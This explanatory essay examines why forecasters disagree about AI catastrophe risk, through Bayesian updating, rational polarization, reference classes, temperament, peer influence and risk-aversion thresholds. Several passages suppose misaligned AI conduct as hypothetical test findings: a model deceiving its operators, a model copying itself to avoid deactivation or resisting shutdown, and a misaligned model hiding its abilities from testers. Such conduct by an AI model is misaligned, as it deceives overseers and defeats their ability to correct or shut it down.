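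Giving each person one exact credence is a simplification. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability isn't always the best way to express it. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Someone unsure about AI in the same way might hold the whole range from 0.12% to 20%. The bad result would then move her to a wider range, from 0.6% to 56%, leaving her less sure what to think than before.

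### One result, two readings

People can also disagree about whether a result is a bad sign. If testers catch an AI model deceiving its operators, some people will take this as proof that AI is dangerous, and others as proof that oversight works, since the testers caught the deception.

In an invented example, two researchers, Ana and Ben, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before testers catch a model deceiving someone. Ana thinks models seldom deceive anyone unless a catastrophe is coming. She puts the chance of such a catch at 60% if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if it isn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, so her credence rises to 25%. Ben thinks all models misbehave now and then, and that if a catastrophe comes, it will be because testers missed something. He puts the chance of a catch at 20% if a catastrophe is coming and 60% if it isn't, so his credence falls to 3.6%.

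Ben's reading means that if the testers had caught nothing, he would have had to become more worried and raise his estimate to 18%, while Ana would have lowered hers to 5%. If either result would have reassured him, he isn't following the evidence.

Some participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed in this way about its best crux, a finding by METR or a similar group that AI models can copy themselves and avoid deactivation. Two sceptics with the aliases Gus and Kim said such a finding would raise their estimates from 0.5% and 0.02%, respectively, to 5%. Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3%, ending up less worried than either sceptic.

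Ume reasoned that a misaligned model with these abilities would either be able to cause a catastrophe or be clever enough to hide what it could do, so a model that openly showed its abilities to testers would probably be aligned. Ume's figures also imply a small rise, to about 64%, if nobody makes such a finding, so Ume wouldn't be reassured either way.

Members of the concerned group disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would be a good or a bad sign. Vincent's answers imply that such growth would raise his estimate from 30% to 60%. He thought economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world have a lot in common. Stella's answers imply that it would lower her estimate from 10% to 1%. She pointed out that the question excluded production by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

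Some of these differences may arise because participants imagined different events. When asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may picture a machine defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the two might react in the same way to the same real event.

### When it is rational to move in opposite directions

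Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that people can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence, which many psychologists have treated as a clear sign of irrationality. In one of their examples, Smith and Jones leave an unfinished chess game in the faculty lounge, and two colleagues glance at the board and see that white is winning. Both reason correctly, but the one who believes Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who believes Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

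Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions, even though they agree on how the evidence depends on its causes and differ only in their priors. If they agree on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, both must move in the same direction, however far apart they started. They can move in opposite directions if something else also affects the evidence and they disagree about it, such as who has the white pieces in the chess game.

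Ana and Ben disagree about how often harmless models misbehave. They could agree that the catch is a bad sign if harmless models rarely misbehave and a good sign if they often do, and even agree on all the percentages. But if Ana were 90% sure that harmless models rarely misbehave and Ben were 90% sure that they often do, Ana would still end up at 21% and Ben at 4.5%.

The same condition applies to meeting in the middle. When two people can't rationally move apart, they must both raise their estimates or both lower them, so they can't rationally move towards each other from opposite sides either. Someone who expects reasonable sceptics and reasonable worriers to meet halfway after seeing the same test results is therefore assuming a situation in which they could also reasonably move further apart.

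Ana and Ben's disagreement closely resembles one that the psychologist Scott Plous found in a 1991 study of nuclear power. Supporters and opponents read the same account of a real breakdown that safety measures had contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have thought breakdowns are inevitable and usually contained, while opponents thought a safe plant wouldn't have them.

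Mixed evidence can have the same effect. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deters crime and another that found it doesn't, and each group became more confident. This could be bias, but a supporter could also have a reason to discount the unwelcome study. Suppose she is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and also thinks that most experts disagree with her and that researchers tend to find what they expect. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose for illustration, her confidence rises to about 88%. Many people on both sides of the AI dispute think the other side's research is biased, so mixed evidence could make them more confident too.

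Jern and colleagues claim only that these experiments can't show that people reasoned badly, not that they reasoned well. When they filled in suitable models with random probabilities, beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials. Rational divergence was therefore fairly uncommon but not extremely rare in these trials, though random probabilities can't show how common it is in real disputes.

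Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that these models can explain lasting disagreement and opposite reactions, but can't justify beliefs that drift in a predictable direction. If a student can tell that a year of reading about AI will leave her more worried, whatever the reading contains, then on the standard assumptions either she should be more worried now or her later worry won't be fully rational. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable drift can be rational, but to show this he has to reject some of the standard assumptions.

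### Why unlimited evidence may not be enough

In the table, six bad results were enough to bring the sceptic and the concerned person together. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that this holds generally: someone who gives the truth at least some probability will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. Two people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing, whatever their priors.

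*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that agreement depends on people knowing how to interpret the evidence. In its model, two people watch an endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*, and try to learn which of two states the world is in. If they know how often *a* appears in each state, they will learn the answer and agree. If they are unsure, they will still learn exactly how often *a* appears, but that frequency could have arisen in either state. Each person's final odds on one state are their prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable they think that frequency is in that state than in the other.

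Suppose that after a million tests everyone knows that 30% of AI models deceive their operators. The sceptic and the concerned person agree that this rate is five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic ends up putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.6% and the concerned person at 56%, where a single bad result had left them. Another million tests would make no difference, because they already know the rate and the tests don't show what it implies about catastrophe.

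Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a little doubt about how to read the evidence can cause a large disagreement. For any version of the model in which two people would eventually agree, some vanishingly small doubt would make both almost certain that their beliefs will end up far apart. Each can be nearly sure that she will learn the truth and that the other person won't.

Doubts of this kind are often reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, inspectors search a country for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if they find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if every AI model failed a test for deception, including models too simple to deceive anybody, researchers would begin to doubt the test.

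The theorem doesn't predict that AI experts will stay apart, but it does mean nobody can assume they will agree if they just wait long enough. In the paper's main example, agreement breaks down if people think very surprising frequencies are unlikely but not extremely unlikely. It survives if the probabilities fall quickly, as in a bell curve. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that when the doubt is small, beliefs can stay close for long periods before they separate. Since AI experts have only a few years of relevant evidence, what happens with infinite evidence may never matter to them.

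### Where the starting points come from

None of this explains why one person starts at 0.12% and another at 20%. Part of the reason seems to be that they choose different reference classes, the sets of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The sceptics tended to start from humanity's long survival in a slowly changing world, while the concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

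Before considering any evidence about AI, two forecasters can reach very different estimates of the chance that humans will die out this century, depending on which past cases they start from. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, so a forecaster who sees this century as one more of the same might put the chance at about 1 in 3,000, or 0.03%. Another forecaster might start from large mammals. If one in five of those species died out after humans arrived, a figure invented for this example, her estimate would be 20%.

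Experience of a slow-moving world is a good guide to some things. People often underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread and how long the old one lasts. Predictions of disaster also have a poor record. A sceptic using the alias Blake listed several that hadn't come true, including the population bomb, the panic over Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug.

But this record is flawed because only survivors can compile it. A species that is about to die out has also survived until now. Nearly all of the 3,000 centuries also passed before anyone had a technology that could kill everyone, so surviving them is weak evidence about the dangers of new technologies. Blake admitted that the question of nuclear war was still unsettled. And Y2K may not have been a false alarm, since programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand.

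Unlike the long record of human survival, the comparison with other species includes a newcomer that plans better than everyone already there. It also shows that such a newcomer can wipe out others without hating them, by taking the land and food they need. Teshi, one of the concerned participants, expected AI to shape the planet's future much as humans, rather than other mammals, now shape most of its surface.

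The comparison with mammoths also leaves out a lot. People design, train and test AI systems before releasing them, but mammoths did none of this with humans. Humans evolved to compete for food and territory, and Blake doubted that an AI with no genes to pass on would want to multiply in the same way. He also remarked that nobody has tried to kill every cockroach, and that most extinctions have taken far longer than a human lifetime, which matters for a forecast that ends in 2100. Although many species died out, they all met the same newcomer, humans, so in one sense they are a single case.

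The concerned participants respond to the point about design by arguing that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the right goals, so the fact that people build it may not help much. Comparing AI with mammoths can't settle this claim about alignment.

Forecasters can also use more than one reference class. Wesley, another concerned participant, said people should be wary of extremely confident starting points because different classes point to different priors. With the rough figures above, someone who gave the mammals 1% of the weight and human history 99% would start at 0.23%, almost double the sceptics' median. A sceptic could answer that even if the comparison is fair, it doesn't imply a 20% chance by 2100, because superintelligence would first have to arrive and then act quickly.

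Choosing a reference class is partly a matter of taste, but people can also check the facts about the cases in it. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the study after learning that they had overestimated how badly other species fared once humans arrived.

### Long arguments against base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Some people set base rates aside when they have a detailed argument about the case at hand, and others hardly ever do. The concerned participants were more willing than the sceptics to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. They thought AI would change the world so much that base rates would be a poor guide. The sceptics thought the world is too complicated for arguments with several steps to predict it well.

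Bayes' rule can express this difference too, by treating the existence of a persuasive argument as evidence. With invented numbers again, suppose that if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that someone will have made a persuasive argument that it will by now. If the chance of an equally persuasive argument is 45% when no catastrophe is coming, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a sceptic who starts at 0.12% moves to 0.24%. If that chance is just 0.9%, the ratio is 100, and she moves to 11%. A sceptic who has seen many equally convincing arguments turn out to be wrong could follow every step of this one, find no mistake and still stay near 0.24%.

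Both sides knew that their own approach could fail. The concerned participants knew of technologies that people had expected to transform society but that turned out not to matter much. The sceptics knew that no reference class fits an unusual event perfectly and that major changes are sometimes fast. Someone could in principle go through old multi-step arguments about new technologies and count how many proved right, but they would have to decide which arguments were similar enough to include, which is another choice of reference class.

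So continued disagreement among experts about AI doesn't prove that either side is ignoring the evidence, or show where their priors came from. Bayes' rule only describes how to update a prior, so whether differing priors can be justified is a separate question. A sceptic may have reached 0.12% by studying how earlier technologies spread, or because she has always expected things to turn out fine. In either case, she could respond to every later test result in the same way.

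## What is known about temperament and peer groups as causes

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of the temperament theory, which would be to give a few hundred AI experts a personality questionnaire, ask for their P(doom), and see how closely the two are correlated. Researchers have measured the personalities of people who work on AI safety and have collected thousands of estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but apparently never both from the same experts, so the evidence about temperament is all indirect.

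### How much a trait could explain

Psychologists usually describe the link between a trait and an opinion with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. If the correlation between experts' anxiety and their P(doom) were 0.2, differences in anxiety would account for 4% of the variation in their estimates.

A correlation of 0.2 between experts' anxiety and their estimates would be visible in a large group. If both followed bell curves, about 56% of the more anxious half would give an above-median estimate, compared with 44% of the calmer half. But comparing only equally anxious experts would reduce the standard deviation of their estimates by only 2%. A 20% reduction would require a correlation of 0.6.

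A correlation of 0.2 is also easy to miss, because researchers need about 200 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Personality tests of the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration could have detected only a correlation of about 0.4 or more. LEAP's 339 experts would be a large enough sample for a correlation of 0.2.

### Philosophers and their personalities

James's theory was about philosophers, and psychologists have since tested versions of it. In 2009, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely reported that extraverts were more likely than introverts to think people can be free and responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. Their participants weren't professional philosophers, who might be better at keeping their personalities out of their work.

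Yaden and Anderson, in *The psychology of philosophy*, asked 314 professional philosophers 30 central philosophical questions and measured their personalities, numeracy, well-being and life experiences. They found little or no evidence that personality predicts philosophical views. Some of the other psychological traits did predict some views, but a study that tests this many links will find a few by chance. Personality researchers commonly use five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious, sad or moody). Five traits and 30 questions make 150 pairs, and about seven or eight of those would pass the usual test for significance even if personality had no effect.

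Links between psychology and opinion also tend to weaken when researchers account for other differences between people. *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023) reports two studies with a total of 1,299 philosophers and laypeople. People who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more likely to be atheists, for example. But most links between puzzle scores and philosophical views disappeared once the analysis controlled for factors such as numeracy and a preference for open-minded thinking.

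Philosophers, like AI experts, know one another's arguments and still disagree. If personality hardly predicts philosophers' views, that is some reason to doubt that it explains much of the dispute over AI. It is only a weak reason, because few people feel anxious about the metaphysics of free will, and anxiety might well matter more when the question is whether everyone will die.

### The personalities of alignment researchers

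The closest thing to a personality study of AI experts is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that these researchers were more neurotic, open, conscientious and extraverted than the general population, with the biggest difference in neuroticism. They suggest that heightened sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety.

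That would fit the temperament theory, but the theory tries to explain why some AI experts worry more than others. Testing it requires comparing alignment researchers with AI researchers who think the danger is remote. Berg and colleagues instead compared them with the general population, using scores from the paper that validated the questionnaire. Most of the respondents were under 30 and the great majority were men, so the two groups probably differed in much more than their interest in AI. Causation could also run the other way, since thinking about human extinction all day might make anyone anxious. The published results include no estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, so they can't show whether the more neurotic researchers were also more pessimistic.

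People whose careers focus on the dangers of AI can be optimists by temperament, contrary to the stereotype of the gloomy doomer. About 18% of the respondents helped to lead an alignment organisation, and many of these leaders were extremely optimistic, agreeing with statements unrelated to AI, such as that they had a "glass-half-full" mentality. Someone who starts an organisation to prevent a disaster presumably has to believe both that the disaster is possible and that effort can prevent it. The finding is fragile because it rests on only about 22 leaders.

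Berg and colleagues could also use respondents' psychological questionnaires to predict their positions on several alignment questions with better than chance accuracy. The most useful predictor of whether people supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, as more than 60% did, was how much they valued liberty, which is a moral value rather than a temperament. People who more strongly preferred a small sum of money now to a larger one later were a little keener on theoretical alignment research. The correlation was 0.19, which Berg and colleagues call moderate, though it accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Their exploratory survey made a great many comparisons, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong in about 3 of every 100.

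It isn't clear which personality traits should go with a high P(doom). Research on risk-taking offers some guidance. According to the review of human studies in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), people high in neuroticism take fewer risks and people high in openness take more. Alignment researchers score high on both traits, so the two effects would work against each other. *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer* (2023) describes the findings in this field as partly inconsistent, with some researchers linking risk-taking to low agreeableness and others naming agreeableness and extraversion as the main predictors. Taking a risk is also different from estimating one, since two people can agree on the odds of a parachuting accident even if only one of them is willing to jump.

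Informal reports are also mixed. A forum post, *How much do personal biases in risk assessment affect …*, speculates that anxious people worry most about AI and thrill-seekers least, and asks readers to describe themselves. The poster fitted his own theory, with high concern, low tolerance for risk and a tendency to anxiety. A former professional poker player who climbs, scuba-dives and reports very low neuroticism fits the theory less well, having rated the danger as medium by the forum's standards and extremely high by the public's. Another respondent had a medium level of concern and a low tolerance for risk. Four volunteers are too few to settle the question.

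### Whether people who fear AI fear everything

Members of the public who worry about one effect of AI usually worry about others. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, asked about 16 possible concerns and found an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of them. A general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation across all 16. An anxious temperament could produce this pattern, but a low opinion of AI could do so just as easily. People who fear AI because of their temperament should also fear things unrelated to AI, and all 16 concerns were about AI.

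The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a better test, because its experts and superforecasters estimated several kinds of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the forecasts as highly correlated across topics. Participants who thought disaster from AI more likely also tended to think disaster from nuclear weapons and biological threats more likely, as the temperament theory predicts.

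The medians for human extinction by 2100 point the same way.

| Cause of extinction | Experts on that danger | Superforecasters | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

Experts and superforecasters are much further apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates is almost the same in both comparisons. Much of their disagreement about AI may therefore have little to do with AI.

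Other things besides temperament could produce this pattern. A low opinion of governments could raise a person's odds for every danger, and someone who thinks it is nearly impossible to kill everyone will give low odds to extinction by any route. An AI might also start a nuclear war or design a virus, so anyone who fears AI has a reason to fear those too. And people who choose to study nuclear war probably thought it was dangerous before they started, so specialists in any danger may be more worried about it than generalists are.

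Social circles may be another cause of the disagreement. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. But if the experts had simply repeated the movement's views, they would have rated the risk from nuclear war lower. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* is the movement's best-known work on these risks, put the chance of a nuclear existential catastrophe by 2120 at 0.1%. The experts put the chance of nuclear extinction alone, over a shorter period, at 0.55%.

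The pattern may also come partly from how people write down small probabilities. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) measures how widely the roughly 160 forecasters differed. The paper gives annual risks, which convert to the following risks for the period up to 2100.

| Cause of extinction | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
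|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1.1 million | 1% | 37% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 0.1% | 4% |
| Natural dangers, excluding disease | 1 in 6.6 million | 0.005% | 1% |

The last row is the most revealing because it covers events such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, which don't depend on anyone's view of technology or government, yet the high estimate is about 66,000 times the low one. A 1% chance by 2100 is about 40 times what a forecaster would estimate from humanity having survived 3,000 centuries. Some of these people may believe the world is that dangerous, but others may use 1% to mean "very unlikely", while their colleagues write one in a million to mean the same thing. If each person uses numbers the same way for every danger, forecasts for different dangers will correlate even if everyone is equally calm.

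These figures leave out forecasters who answered exactly zero (7 of 163 for AI, 10 of 161 for nuclear war and 9 of 159 for natural dangers). Superforecasters gave most of the zeros. Grilo supposes they meant an astronomically low risk rather than none.

Forecasts of improbable good events could help show whether people give high odds to disaster because they are gloomy or because they avoid very small numbers. A gloomy person should give high odds to an improbable disaster but low odds to an improbable triumph, such as a cure for all cancers by 2035, while someone who avoids small numbers should give high odds to both. In the AI Impacts surveys, many researchers saw a real chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. That looks more like avoiding small numbers than gloom, though it could also be a reasonable view of a powerful technology.

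The tournament's organisers favour motivated reasoning as an explanation. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their views, and who do so more freely when their forecasts are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong.

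General gloom would probably have shown up in the short-range forecasts too, so its absence there counts against the simplest version of the temperament theory. A defender could say that everyone restrained their temperament because they expected those forecasts to be scored. But beliefs about AI could also explain the pattern, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities should expect little harm in the next two years and a great deal later. Long deadlines also protect optimists from embarrassment. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2100 at one in a billion, and nobody will be able to score that forecast for a long time.

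The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every danger. But people often assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate could have done well on this measure just by expecting others to agree. The finding therefore does not establish that better judges are less worried.

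A reader of the institute's announcement proposed that openness explained the gap. About 51% of the experts had dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, for whom spending months on forecasts was normal. The experts who stayed might therefore be unusually open to strange activities, and so to strange conclusions. The reader also expected the people most concerned about AI to score higher in neuroticism, and suggested giving every participant a Big Five test. One participant replied that he had stayed because he had promised to, because he believed in forecasting, and for the money.

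### Yudkowsky and Soares on the charge of pessimism

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptic known as Blake accused the other side of a "bias towards catastrophe". He thought they could imagine disastrous futures much more easily than benign ones, and that this distorted their probability estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar charge in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

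They say they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology and several other technologies. They also expect they worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They believe in the goodness of humanity and think the future will probably be wonderful if people avoid wiping themselves out. In a footnote, they describe themselves as realists rather than optimists or pessimists by disposition.

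If this is accurate, the two are exceptions to the pattern in the tournament. It also contradicts LeCun's suggestion that doomers have a low opinion of people. But the evidence is their own word, which they gave in reply to the accusation. They also compare themselves with the average person, who may be more afraid of nuclear power than most engineers. Even if they are exceptions, the general tendency could still exist.

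Their reply also covers only one kind of temperament. A person can be cheerful and still have a lasting taste for bold theories or dramatic conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect either a wonderful future or none at all, and they mostly don't fear a bleak one in between. A critic could see this as a disposition towards extremes, which their optimism about biotechnology doesn't disprove. But a person of any temperament who shared their view of superintelligence would make the same all-or-nothing forecast.

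The rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is about how to judge the case for doom. They ask the reader to imagine someone who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. The prediction is so specific that it will almost certainly fail unless something powerful is steering towards it. A writer could invent hundreds of stories in which it comes true and hundreds in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the chance about half. They think a future that is good for humans is a similarly narrow target, and that current methods give people little ability to aim an AI at it.

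This is a fair answer to Blake, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the target, it doesn't matter which stories come to mind most easily. But many sceptics would reject the comparison. They expect people to design, test and correct AI systems as they go, and they think this makes good outcomes much more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the arguments have to be judged on their merits. Doing so would settle how dangerous AI is, but it wouldn't explain why capable people who have judged the same arguments still disagree.

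### Whose change of mind would matter

The adversarial collaboration measured how sensitive people thought they were to their peers' views, since each group's most informative question was about its own peers changing their minds.

The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues report that a yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The five alignment researchers in the concerned group's question were Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Soares and Neel Nanda. Soares and Nanda had both reviewed Carlsmith's argument.

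Each group paid less attention to the other's authorities. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't change their estimates if those researchers became less worried, and two would worry a little less. One sceptic, Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their arguments didn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later. The concerned participants took somewhat more notice of superforecasters, and their own median estimate would rise to 28% if the superforecasters' median reached 5%.

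This could be conformity. People may find it uncomfortable to disagree with their group, or may fear losing friends, invitations or work. It could also be a sensible use of information. A sceptic who respects superforecasters and hears that they have become worried can infer that something surprising has happened, even before she knows what. Rosenberg and colleagues favour the second explanation.

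The answers offer a few hints. If the superforecasters' median rose from 0.38% to 5%, their odds would rise about fourteenfold and the median sceptic's about tenfold. The sceptics would change their odds almost as much as their peers, as they might if they saw the same evidence or were following the group. The concerned participants would change more than their peers, with their median falling by more than two thirds, to 6%, if the alignment researchers halved their estimates. People who only wanted to stay in line with the group would have no reason to change more than it did. However, these were ten-minute forecasts, and some participants may have imagined a bigger change of mind than the question described.

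Gus added that his response would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds, which is consistent with treating them as a source of information. An experiment could test whether people use their peers' opinions this way or conform to them. Experimenters could tell participants that their peers had become more worried, then show them all the evidence the peers had seen. If the peers' opinion mattered only as a sign of hidden evidence, it should then lose most of its influence. If participants were conforming, it should keep its influence but lose it when they could answer in private.

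Two groups can keep disagreeing even if their members influence each other only by sharing information, because each group trusts different people and mostly hears from those who already share its outlook. Agreement within a group can also look like stronger evidence than it is. If five alignment researchers halve their estimates after reading the same paper, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one careful reader's opinion of it. A participant in the earlier tournament suspected that strong team identities made both sides stubborn.

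In a survey, AE Studio asked alignment researchers for their own views and for their guesses about their community's views. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they believed their colleagues were. These differences are some evidence that the researchers hadn't simply adopted what they took to be the group's opinion.

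So on these questions, alignment researchers weren't privately conforming to their peers, though they may still do so in public. If people who expect slow progress keep quiet at conferences, attendees will overestimate how many colleagues expect AGI soon. In written comments, which Berg and colleagues summarised with a language model, respondents described the community as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few leading thinkers.

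### Professions and the heads of AI companies

Peer groups often form within professions, so if peers or training strongly shaped people's expectations, members of different professions should make different forecasts. LEAP's first three waves asked about AI's abilities, adoption and effects on society. Murphy and colleagues report that the differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy were small and rarely significant. This counts against the idea that economists are sceptical about AI because of their training, or that programmers are excited about it because they work with it every day. Professions may still disagree about catastrophe. Field found that safety researchers were much less likely than other AI professionals to call catastrophic risks overstated.

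When LEAP published these results in November 2025, the heads of the leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than most of the panel expected. The company leaders may have known something the panel didn't, since they see their companies' models before outsiders do. They may also have had a financial reason to predict rapid progress, because investors will pay more for a company that is three years from human-level AI than for one that is thirty years away. Or they may run AI companies because they already expected AI to transform the world.

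How much weight to give the leaders' forecasts depends on which of these explanations is right. If inside knowledge caused the gap, outsiders should move towards the leaders' view. If money caused it, outsiders should discount that view. If the leaders chose their careers because of their beliefs, the gap mainly reflects what they thought when they started, and outsiders should look at the reasons the leaders had then.

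### Selection into jobs, and money

Selection can create a large difference of opinion between professions even if no job changes anyone's mind. Imagine 1,000 graduate students in machine learning, 100 of whom are very worried about catastrophe. Suppose 20% of the worried students and 2% of the others go into AI safety. The field then gains 20 very worried researchers and 18 others, so 53% of its new researchers are very worried, compared with 8% of the students who go elsewhere. Someone who surveyed both groups ten years later might conclude that safety research makes people fearful or that ordinary AI work makes them complacent, even though nobody's beliefs had changed since graduate school.

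People also leave jobs because of their views. When a worried researcher resigns from an AI company, as Coxon did from Anthropic, the average level of worry among the remaining staff falls. It rises when a worried researcher joins because she wants careful people involved. Both kinds of move are common enough in AI that a company's average opinion at any one time is weak evidence of how the work affects people's views.

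Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they change jobs to separate selection from influence. A difference in views that exists before the move would suggest selection, and one that grows afterwards would suggest influence. LEAP keeps the same members from wave to wave, so researchers could eventually use it for this if enough of its experts move between universities, companies and safety organisations.

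Money could affect experts on every side. An engineer with shares in an AI company would lose a lot of money if governments halted its work, which gives her a reason to hope the danger is small. A safety researcher's salary may depend on donors who believe the danger is large. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, paid for the adversarial collaboration and supported LEAP, so a participant in the dispute helped fund research that measures it. That doesn't make the results wrong, and some of them are awkward for people who worry about AI.

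It is harder to say which predictions the head of an AI company has a financial incentive to make. A warning that AI might kill everyone could frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. Murphy and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that whole classes of jobs will go away, which is unlikely to reassure the public but might impress investors. Since a financial incentive could explain either a warning or a reassurance, neither is good evidence that the incentive influenced what was said.

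LEAP's comparison of professions is a better test of whether financial stakes affect forecasts. If they had a strong effect, people who work in the AI industry should expect clearly faster progress than economists or policy specialists, and the difference was small. But most people in industry have far less at stake than a founder whose fortune depends on one company. The panel's members also answer as individuals and earn more for accurate forecasts. A chief executive speaks for a company and isn't rewarded for accuracy in this way, so his public forecast may differ from the one he would give in a survey like LEAP's.

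## How people with the same odds can respond differently

Two experts can agree on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. One may care more about what humanity would lose, or be less willing to take risks. If most of the dispute came from such differences, better evidence about AI would do little to settle it.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that building a very powerful AI will bring either a benefit worth B or a disaster that costs L, both compared with not building it. If the chance of disaster is p, going ahead pays on average only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, which means that

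p < B / (B + L)

Someone who thinks disaster would be 9 times as bad as success would be good should build the AI only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. For someone who thinks disaster would be 99 times as bad, the chance must be below 1%. If both put the chance at 5%, only the first should build it. They will agree on what to do only if new evidence moves their shared estimate below 1% or above 10%.

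Under this rule, when two experts share a threshold, their disagreement about the odds matters in practice only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of it. If they put the chance at 0.12% and 20%, and both set the threshold at 5%, they should choose opposite policies. If both set it at 0.01%, they should both refuse to build.

### What moves the line

People who agree on the odds can respond differently partly because some are more risk-averse than others. Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient that shows how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of a person's consumption is worth the same to her. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount to her life.

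Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. For people with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With a coefficient of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4%. Jones made up the annual risk figure for illustration. He adds that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because they have more to gain from higher living standards.

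Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what one-off chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for economic growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. Their answers, in the middle column below, vary enormously with risk aversion. (Their text gives the second as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk | The same, if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
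|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The lowest figure depends heavily on how the model values being alive. It implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 times what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts the ratio at about six for the United States, based on standard estimates of the value of a life. The last column uses his ratio in Growiec and Prettner's model, which makes the highest acceptable risk about seven times the lowest, rather than 40,000 times. With a sevenfold gap, two people who agree on a 20% risk can still choose opposite policies.

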